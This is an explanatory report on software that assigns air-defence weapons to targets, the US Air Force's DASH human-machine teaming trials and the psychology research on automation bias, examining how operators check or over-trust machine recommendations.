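Software can also match weapons to targets without a central computer. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each unit knows only its own weapons and the targets it can observe. It bids for a target according to how much its shot would improve the overall result, and the units then exchange messages to settle conflicts. Bids that do not conflict can go ahead together because their benefits add up. In simulations, the method gave better assignments than two earlier distributed methods and needed less communication, which matters because radio transmissions can reveal a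 unit's position.

Metaheuristics are general search strategies that start with one or more complete plans and try to improve them. Genetic algorithms combine parts of good plans. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse plan so that the search does not get stuck on one that small changes cannot improve. Tabu search temporarily forbids undoing recent changes so that the search does not keep returning to the same plans. One of the planners that Benaskeur and colleagues tested used this method. Ahuja and colleagues used exchanges, in which a weapon moves from one threat to another, a weapon from that threat moves to a third, and so on. A single exchange turns the greedy plan in the worked example into the best plan.

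These methods can stop early and still return a usable plan. Researchers often describe them as working in "real time", but that can still leave a crew very little time to act. *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, Mobility Engineering Technology's summary of a US Air Force dissertation, defines the term as fast enough to give a solution "before the oncoming targets reached their goals". A plan that arrived one second before impact might meet that definition, but nobody would have time to check it, and the interceptor probably couldn't reach its target in time.

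Neural networks can learn policies for assigning weapons, just as they can for scheduling radar looks. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its system outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. No system can find a better assignment than an exact algorithm that runs to the end, so its advantage over the exact algorithms must be in speed or in cases where they had to stop early. Exact algorithms can solve small problems in milliseconds, so learned policies have more to offer when the attack unfolds over time. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a large language model for assigning weapons in such attacks.

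### Shooting, looking and shooting again

In the dynamic version, the crew shoots, observes which threats have survived and shoots again, which saves ammunition. Two interceptors that each have a 70% chance of stopping a threat will stop it 91% of the time, whether the crew fires them together or in turn. Firing in turn, the crew needs the second one only 30% of the time and uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2. In another version, the crew must decide how many interceptors to keep for a second wave that it can predict only in terms of probabilities.

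A perfect plan would need a response for every possible combination of surviving threats, and 30 threats allow more than a billion combinations. Pytlak and colleagues use a shortcut called a receding horizon. The software plans all the remaining rounds, but the crew fires only the first. The software then removes the destroyed threats and plans again.

In simulations with 400 weapons and 400 threats, firing in three rounds roughly halved the value of the surviving threats compared with firing everything at once. About 40 threats survived either way, but those left after three rounds were less dangerous. With 20 weapons against 80 threats, firing in rounds brought no clear gain because there were too few weapons to fire again at survivors. With 40 weapons against 20 threats, no threats survived the three rounds, but firing everything at once left an average of only 0.3.

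The simulation simplified the software's task. No new threats arrived, every round lasted long enough to observe the results, and every kill assessment was correct. In the time budget for the missile travelling at 300 metres per second, keeping the option of a second shot used 15 of the crew's 45 seconds. If an assessment wrongly reports a kill, the software stops allocating weapons to a missile that is still a threat.

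A much simpler rule, spreading shots evenly over the surviving threats, can also do well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* for a defender with a fixed number of shots per round. It is the best possible rule if all the threats are equally hard to destroy or if there are only two shots per round. If the number of shots grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule clears an attack at most a fixed number of rounds later than the best plan would, however large the attack is. The rule doesn't use kill probabilities, so errors in estimating them can't affect it.

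The rule does best when the aim is to clear the attack quickly and worst when the aim is to destroy every threat by a deadline. Chen and colleagues show that, with two threats and a deadline, a longer deadline shifts more of the first round towards the harder threat. Two programs with different goals could therefore recommend different shots from the same data, and each could be right for its goal. An operator who sees only the recommended shot cannot tell which goal the program was given.

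### When the threat may be a friend

The standard formula has no term for the probability that a track is friendly, because an earlier step has already labelled every track in the sum as hostile.

In the worked example, suppose threat 2 has only a 90% chance of being hostile, and that hitting a friendly aircraft counts as a loss of 100 on the same scale. Firing A at it removes an average of 0.9 × 0.75 × 8 = 5.4 units of threat, but also causes an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.75 × 100 = 7.5. The shot is worth 5.4 − 7.5 = −2.1, so the crew should hold fire. An optimiser that assumes the threat is certainly hostile still values the shot at 0.75 × 8 = 6 and recommends it.

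With this doubt included, the "best" assignment is worth 7 − 2.1 = 4.9. The greedy plan is worth about 7.4, because it sends the less accurate weapon to the aircraft that may be friendly. Firing both weapons at threat 1 is worth the most of the three, 9.4. An exact method that leaves out this kind of doubt can therefore produce a worse plan than a rough method.

The correction is mathematically simple. The expected value of destroying threat 2 is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, and the same optimiser will give the right answer if it uses −2.8 instead of 8 and is free to leave that threat alone. *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Park and El-Amine, 2023) similarly shows that when target information is uncertain, planning for either the average or the worst case becomes an ordinary problem with different inputs. The paper also offers a model that minimises regret, the gap between the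 chosen plan and the best plan in hindsight. The harder step is organisational, since someone has to put a number on killing people on the defender's own side, and the identification software has to pass on a trustworthy probability.

### Recommendations that flip

Even software that accounts for a threat's identity can change its advice abruptly. This table gives the total value of three plans as threat 2 becomes more likely to be hostile.

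| Chance that threat 2 is hostile | Both weapons at threat 1 | A at threat 1, B at threat 2 | B at threat 1, A at threat 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | **9.4** | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 95% | **9.4** | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 96% | 9.4 | 8.7 | **9.8** |
| 100% | 9.4 | 9.6 | **13.0** |

The software recommends leaving threat 2 alone when the estimate is below about 95.6%, and firing its best weapon at it when the estimate is higher. One more radar look could easily move the estimate from 95% to 96%, or back. At 95%, the two leading plans differ by less than 5% in score, but one of them might kill a friendly crew. An operator who sees only the top plan can't tell that the choice was close, or that it depended on the identity of threat 2.

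Engineers mostly treat flipping as a problem of efficiency, because an interceptor that keeps changing targets in flight loses speed in every turn. Ostermann and colleagues add a penalty for switching to every pairing that was not in the previous plan, and freeze an interceptor's assignment once it is close to its target. They keep the penalty small, so it matters only when two options are nearly equal. To prevent needless changes, they rely mainly on the goal of keeping interceptors fast. In *Multiobjective Missile Rescheduling Problem*, Silav (2017) treats stability as a separate goal and weighs it against the defence's effectiveness when a ship group has to revise its missile schedule.

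A steadier recommendation is easier for a crew to read, but it can also hide a change they need to know about. In the example, suppose the software has already assigned A to threat 2 and the switching cost is 0.5. If the chance that the aircraft is hostile falls from 96% to 95%, the plan stays the same, which is reasonable because the alternative is only 0.45 better. With a switching cost of 3, it would stay the same even at 92%, where the expected harm from firing at threat 2 already exceeds the benefit. A safer design would apply the switching cost to small changes in score, but never to new doubt about whether the target is hostile.

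## How good are machine recommendations compared with those of human crews?

The assignment that the formula ranks best can still be useless, for example because the weapon's infrared seeker cannot detect the target through cloud. Trials with crews are needed to find out how often that happens. The US Air Force ran three in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They involved slower decisions than those in missile defence, and crews without software in the second and third trials needed roughly 10 to 20 minutes per problem.

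Each DASH lasted two weeks and covered one kind of decision. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the procedure. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post, first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools. Programmers watched them, wrote software to help, and then tested it with battle managers in similar battles.

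### DASH 1: possible actions

In April 2025, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software to list the actions a crew could take on an object under the rules of engagement, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh once the crews had the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

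The crews did the unaided run first, so they had more practice when they used the software. Practice alone seems unlikely to have made them seven times as fast within two weeks, but it may explain some of the gain. The Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by having some crews do the later battles without software.

### DASH 2: weapons for targets

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team worked on "matching effectors", the Air Force's term for weapon-target assignment. The real task is more complicated than the assignment formula. One job can need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, as Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The options also included Army missile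 defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. For each order, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

In an Air Force experiment, AI answered in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

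Other figures for speed are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, said that the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared options produced per minute and concluded that the software was 400 times as fast. Comparing the total time taken instead, the same figures make it 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times as fast.

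An answer that takes under 10 seconds is far more than 16 times as fast as one that takes 16 minutes, so Ohlund must have been measuring something else. He may have meant the time until a person read the list and chose, which would be about a minute. If so, the 16-fold speedup is the most useful of these figures, because under approval control nothing happens until the person chooses.

Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Claude was less enthusiastic. He said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The errors were subtle. For example, he says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software proposed using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

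Both statements can be true. Suppose a crew proposes 10 options, of which three are bad, and the software proposes 300, of which 90 are bad. Both error rates are 30%, but someone has to find 90 bad options instead of three. The published figures for DASH 2 don't include the crews' own error rate, so "on par" could mean the crews and the software both did well or both did badly.

About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. This suggests that one fault caused at least two thirds of the bad recommendations. Programmers can correct such a fault, but if a crew meets it during a battle, the second and third options on the list may share it with the first.

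Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the trials, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. A person would have considered the weather unprompted. The crews and the software may therefore have made a similar number of errors, but different ones. This is a good reason to combine them, as long as the crew has time to check the software's recommendations.

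### DASH 3: courses of action

In the third trial, in September 2025, software and human operators had to produce whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for instance, had to include its route, timing, fuel, supporting aircraft and other help along the way. Six companies and an Air Force team wrote the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The judges considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

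In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund himself explained why the comparison was hard on the crews. Most of the operators knew air operations, but some problems concerned other things, such as a disabled Navy vessel or a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The performance data were unclassified approximations of what the operators normally used. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress, and people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

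The software left nothing out, but the company with the 97% score had first cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing pack and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The "under a minute" figure does not include that work. In a war the data would keep changing, and somebody would have to repeat at least part of the preparation.

The result has some value despite these handicaps, because real crews also face stress and problems outside their training. 48% may be a fair estimate of how they would do under those conditions. But it is weak evidence of how software compares with an experienced crew doing familiar work.

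The 97% is also the best tool's score, whereas the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. When the best tool is picked after the test, its score reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and the judges mark 20 plans from each. The highest score would average about 95%. With 200 plans from each tool, it would average about 88%. Luck of this kind cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but it could make a tool that needs close supervision look like one that needs hardly any. The other tools' scores or a second test of the best tool would help show how much luck contributed.

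### Hallucinations

The War Zone's headline attributes "hallucinations" to the software in DASH 2, whereas Ohlund said that his team observed none in DASH 3. The two statements concern different trials and use the word for different faults. A hallucination usually means something a language model has made up, such as a missile that the ship does not carry. In Claude's example, the weapon was real, but the software did not account for the cloud.

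Henley defines hallucinations more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Claude's example would count under that definition, and so might the 3% of the best tool's plans that were not viable. Ohlund most plausibly meant that nobody saw the software invent facts. Such inventions were less likely because the tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had checked, which Breaking Defense describes as a well-known way to reduce hallucinations.

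DASH 3 did not show whether programmers had fixed the fault that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects manually, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Such announcements do not test whether a planner can work out that an infrared weapon is useless under cloud.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a trial called MASH. One company's software listed the possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the courses of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that a job had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. The team also had an extra week's practice by then. In DefenseScoop's *Air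 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that the early trends on speed resembled the previous results. Neither report gives a figure for validity.

Validity matters more when tools are chained, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and no tool corrects another's mistakes, the final plan is sound 73% of the time. The Air Force divides the production of an executable plan into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. Under the same assumptions, 13 steps that are each right 97% of the time would give a sound plan about 67% of the time. People can correct errors between steps, but each check uses some of the time the software saved.

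The latest DASH, which the Air Force reported in September 2026, added rules of engagement that changed during the battle and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed the runs as they happened, but gives no numbers for speed or validity. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, since two competent officers may disagree about which plans are acceptable.

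The same unit holds separate events to test tools closer to everyday use, and one in November 2025 covered replanning missions already under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025).

All the DASH figures come from the Air Force, and no outside body appears to have published an evaluation of them. GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, came closest with *Defense Command and Control*, an audit of the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and weapons. The audit did not assess the DASH results, but it found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing command data, and the officials interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. DASH avoided this obstacle by using unclassified data, so it is still unclear how well the tools would work with the real data.

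### Who marked the answers?

The unit that hosts DASH also helps write the scenarios, enters a team of its own programmers and analyses the results. The published accounts do not explain who judged whether a plan was viable, what criteria they used, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Judges who know this may treat the software's plans more generously or more harshly, depending on how well they expect it to do.

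The organisers have not presented DASH as a formal test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the unit's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his unit was experimenting. Finney said the aim was to show that the process had improved, not that one company's product was better than another's. Their approach is reasonable for deciding what software to ask for next, but it provides much weaker evidence that machines plan better than people.

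A plan's viability also depends on the accuracy of its data. The DASH 3 briefing pack listed the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. If the judges relied on the same numbers, and those numbers were too high, they could pass a plan that used a missile that would usually miss in a real battle.

The accounts of the 2025 trials mention no opponent who tried to deceive the software. If an enemy put out a decoy that looked like a missile launcher, all 300 options for attacking it could be viable by the trial's standards, but every one would waste a weapon. The decoy might also fool people, so deception would not necessarily favour the human crews. But an enemy who discovered what makes the software rank a target first could build decoys to match, and these would fool every crew using that software.

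### Six thousand options

The published results don't include how often crews noticed a bad option and rejected it. The software produced 6,000 options in an hour, 300 for each of 20 problems, and checking them all at 10 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. With three minutes per problem, a person could check only 18 of the 300 options. In practice, the crew therefore chooses among the few that the software ranks first.

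A validity rate for the whole list can therefore be misleading. If 70% of the options are valid and the valid ones come first, the crew may never see a bad one. But software that ignores cloud may fill the first few places with infrared weapons because they would be the best choices on a clear day. None of those would work, even if 70% of the list were still valid.

The harm from a bad recommendation then depends on whether the crew catches it. This table shows the share of accepted recommendations that are bad, assuming the crew looks only at the top recommendation and never rejects a good one. The catch rates are invented.

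| Top recommendations that are valid | Crew catches no bad ones | Crew catches half | Crew catches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 97% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A tool whose recommendations are valid 70% of the time, used by an alert crew, is almost as safe as one whose recommendations are valid 97% of the time but that nobody checks. The share of invalid recommendations that crews catch matters about as much as the share of recommendations that are valid, but DASH has produced public figures only for validity.

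The operators' comments are mixed evidence about the catch rate. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, called some of the plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she was correcting them. She also said they had increased her trust in the system. Growing trust is a success, as Henley treats it, only if the crews trusted the good plans more than the bad ones. DefenseScoop reported that the software's reasons for its rankings made battle managers in DASH 2 more confident. A convincing reason for choosing an infrared weapon might have made them less likely to think about the cloud.

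The crews may also have been least able to check advice about other services' systems, where they needed the most help. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that DASH 2 had made him aware of space, naval and cyber options, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Such an operator gains a lot from a tool that suggests a satellite instead of an aircraft, but has little basis for noticing when it suggests the wrong satellite. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

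The Air Force expects people to do less of the intermediate work as the software improves. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a person "in the loop" helps to build the decision, while a person "on the loop" makes the final choice after the computer has made, ranked and sequenced all the recommendations. Ohlund's version of "on the loop" still requires a person's approval, unlike the academic use of the term. But an operator who has not helped to build a plan has fewer chances to discover what it leaves out.

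A future DASH could easily measure how often crews catch bad recommendations. The organisers would put an option they know to be bad at the top of some lists, without telling the crews which lists, and count how often the crews chose it.

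## What is automation bias, and how can it be told from sensible reliance?

If the DASH organisers were to plant a bad option at the top of a list and a crew chose it, the choice alone would not prove automation bias. The crew may have overlooked evidence against the option, or they may have had no such evidence and sensibly followed a tool that is usually right.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong recommendation, such as firing at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, such as overlooking a missile that is visible on the radar display. Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti,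 2025) treats the two as the same.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may discount its advice even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that research blaming automation bias on too much trust has almost entirely ignored this tendency. Romeo and Conti's review is similarly limited because its 35 studies, with 19,774 participants, were included only if they focused on automation bias or over-reliance. The review is therefore a good guide to what makes over-reliance worse, but a poor guide to how common it is compared with aversion.

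### A flying task with a fallible aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reports the best-known experiment. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

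Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events without an alert, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

Yet the aid improved the students' overall scores. This table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided score for the events with wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other scores from the total.

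| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no alert | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. A student who followed it blindly would have scored 88, still better than working without it. But a student who used the aid when it was right, and stayed as alert as the unaided group when it was wrong, would have scored about 95.

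The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

### Shortcuts, attention and trust

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking information. On this view, people use the aid as a mental shortcut instead of checking the instruments because it usually supplies the answer with less effort.

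Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put more weight on attention. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from whatever seems to be working to the tasks that need it. Too much trust in the aid makes this more likely. They regard complacency and most automation bias as results of the same process.

The two accounts overlap, since a person who takes a shortcut is also paying less attention. They make different predictions when a person has only one task, because no other task is competing for attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting heart traces. Romeo and Conti cite the same review as finding that the difficulty of checking the aid matters more than the number of tasks. Both findings favour the shortcut view.

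Some of the evidence from pilots is also hard to explain by too much trust. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which almost every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

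Alternatively, people may see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students read that a computer indicated a problem with one engine while the gauges indicated a problem with the other, and they were told how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mostly from failing to check. However, a written scenario gives the reader both readings, so it leaves out the effort of looking for them.

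The scenarios also suggested an explanation other than automation bias for some commission errors. When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to shut down a nuclear reactor or do nothing, students tended to choose the shutdown, whichever source supported it. An operator who fires on a wrong recommendation may likewise have been afraid of doing nothing, and might have fired on the same advice from a colleague.

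There is some evidence that people can knowingly set aside their own judgement for a machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and use "weak" for cases in which the person never consults the contrary evidence. They cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants saw another player's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. However, participants could not check the answer before deciding, whereas a radar operator often can.

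### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people checked before accepting a wrong diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair. They had to click on each reading to see it, so the software logged every check.

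One group worked without an aid. In the second group, the aid only diagnosed the fault. In the third, it also recommended actions, and in the fourth, it also carried out those actions once the student approved. The three groups with an aid were told that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

In each aided group, between 36% and 50% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because the groups were small and the percentages represent only five, six and seven people. An earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, found that wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended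 a response.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. This time they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and one knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Of the 77 who caught the error, four had trouble recalling the readings.

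Eleven people is a small number, but ten of them fit an explanation based on attention. The result also weakens a common reassurance about approval control, that logs show the operator opened the evidence before approving a shot, because an operator can open evidence without taking it in.

The second experiment also tested the effect of experience. Half the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times just before the final error made no significant difference.

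An early failure sharply reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As it recovered, they still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, without taking significantly longer. This looks more like better calibration than aversion, although the experiment lasted hours and real operators use the same system for years.

### When following the aid is sensible

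Calibrated reliance means following an aid as far as its accuracy, compared with one's own, justifies. Suppose an operator makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in a hurry and would get 60% right alone, while the aid gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, the decisions divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator right | 54 | 6 |
| Operator wrong | 36 | 4 |

An operator who always follows the aid gets 90 of 100 cases right and accepts all 10 of its errors, while one who always relies on personal judgement gets 60 right. The aid and the operator's own judgement disagree in 42 cases, and the aid is right in 36 of them. So when the operator knows only that the two disagree, the sensible choice is to follow the aid.

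The operator can beat 90 only by knowing when to override the aid. Someone who overrode it in exactly the six cases where it was wrong and they were right would score 96. They would still accept four of the ten wrong recommendations, because their own judgement would also be wrong in those cases. Operators who accept 40% of wrong advice in a test could therefore be performing as well as possible.

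If another operator also overrides the aid six times, but picks the six at random from the 42 disagreements, this operator will score about 86. Both operators followed the aid 94 times out of 100, but the first scored 96 and the second scored less than someone who followed it every time. More agreement therefore doesn't prove bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following an aid too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

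An average of 90% can also be a poor guide to a particular case. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's data contain few people with irregular incomes, but accepts its verdict on such an applicant because it has usually been right. They consider this biased even if the officer has little confidence in his own assessment. Similarly, a battle manager who knew that the DASH 2 software had no weather data would have good reason to reject its recommendation of an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, however good its overall record.

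### What a test must have

An experiment needs at least three things to tell automation bias from sensible reliance.

- Some of the advice must be wrong. If the aid is always right, the most careless operator gets a perfect score.
- The operator must have a usable way to detect the error. Otherwise the test measures only the quality of the aid.
- Other people must do the same task without the aid. If they make the same mistake just as often, the aid did not cause it.

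The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues meets all three conditions. Their second experiment had no unaided group, so it is better evidence about why people accept wrong advice than about how much harm the aid did.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a looser standard. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which would count all four unavoidable errors in the example against the operator. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if someone in the operator's role could have recognised evidence that contradicted the advice. They exclude evidence that the workload leaves no chance to consider. They apply this standard to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to list possible targets in Gaza. They argue that if analysts had only seconds to approve each target, the resulting errors came from misuse of the software, not automation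 bias.

The label given to an error affects who is expected to change. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make errors with computer support, and that it encourages organisations to respond with training that does not address every cause. Training an analyst to be more sceptical will do little to prevent errors if a commander allows five seconds per target.

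Instead of using a separate unaided group, researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to count how often people wrongly switch to the aid's answer and how often they wrongly keep their own. The method can't show whether someone relied on the aid when the two answers match. It is also hard to use in air defence, where an operator with 11 seconds can hardly spend several of them recording a first answer. Recording that answer may also make people more reluctant to change it.

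A test must also include correct advice and count how often people reject it. Otherwise someone who always ignores the aid will look perfectly calibrated. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers skip these counts and only compare how people perform with the aid and alone. By that measure Skitka's aid was simply a success, because the five extra correct responses hide the six that were lost by using it.

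### When most alarms are false

Even an operator who knows an aid's accuracy can misjudge how far to trust an alarm. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and an aid detects 99% of hostile contacts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and the aid flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that are not hostile. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are therefore true.

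It is a mistake, known as base-rate neglect, to assume that an alarm from a "99% accurate" system is 99% likely to be true. The base rate is how common hostile contacts are, and the rarer they are, the more likely it is that a given alarm is false.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

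The aid is equally good in every row. A crew that trains mostly against simulated raids, where half the contacts are hostile, will learn that alarms are almost always true. If they trust alarms the same way in airspace full of airliners, they will be wrong about ten alarms in eleven. A crew used to quiet airspace may dismiss the true alarms when a raid comes.

The sensible response to an alarm with a 9% chance of being correct is to check it, because ignoring it could let a missile through and following it could destroy an airliner, and either would be a disaster. If a second check of the same quality, with independent errors, also indicated a missile, the probability would rise from 9% to 91%.

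Contacts without an alarm are harder to handle. Only one of the remaining 98,902 is hostile. An operator who pays them little attention is using time sensibly, but will probably make an omission error when the hostile one arrives.

### Why rare errors get through

By the same reasoning, a very accurate aid's errors can be harder to catch. If a check takes five seconds and the aid is wrong once in 10 recommendations, an operator spends 50 seconds on checks for each error found. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the operator spends 83 minutes for each error, and nearly all of those checks confirm that the aid was right. People can then easily stop checking, or keep opening the readings without taking them in.

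Suppose operators catch 80% of the errors made by an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 20% of the errors made by one that is wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations, operators miss 20 errors with the less accurate aid and eight with the more accurate one. The more accurate aid is still safer, but each of its errors is four times as likely to go unnoticed, so it reduces missed errors by only 60% while making 90% fewer errors.

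Those catch rates are invented, and the evidence that long runs of success make people check less carefully is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that high accuracy strengthens trust and makes automation bias more likely. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, however, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did no worse than those who had seen five. Seeing the aid fail had a much larger effect, and an operator whose aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations may go an entire posting without seeing it fail.

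## Does time pressure make people follow wrong advice more often?

Time pressure should lead people to accept more wrong advice, because an operator who needs a minute to find a rare error may have only 11 seconds. Experiments that vary the time available partly support this. People in a hurry usually rely on an aid more, but only some of the experiments found that they clearly accepted more errors, and in some conditions they followed advice less.

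### Two predictions

People who are short of time can be expected to check a recommendation less, because comparing it with the raw evidence takes time and accepting it takes almost none. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, add a psychological reason, anchoring. People start from the first piece of information they meet and adjust away from it with effort, and they stop adjusting sooner when they are hurried. Hurried people who see the aid's recommendation first will therefore end up closer to it.

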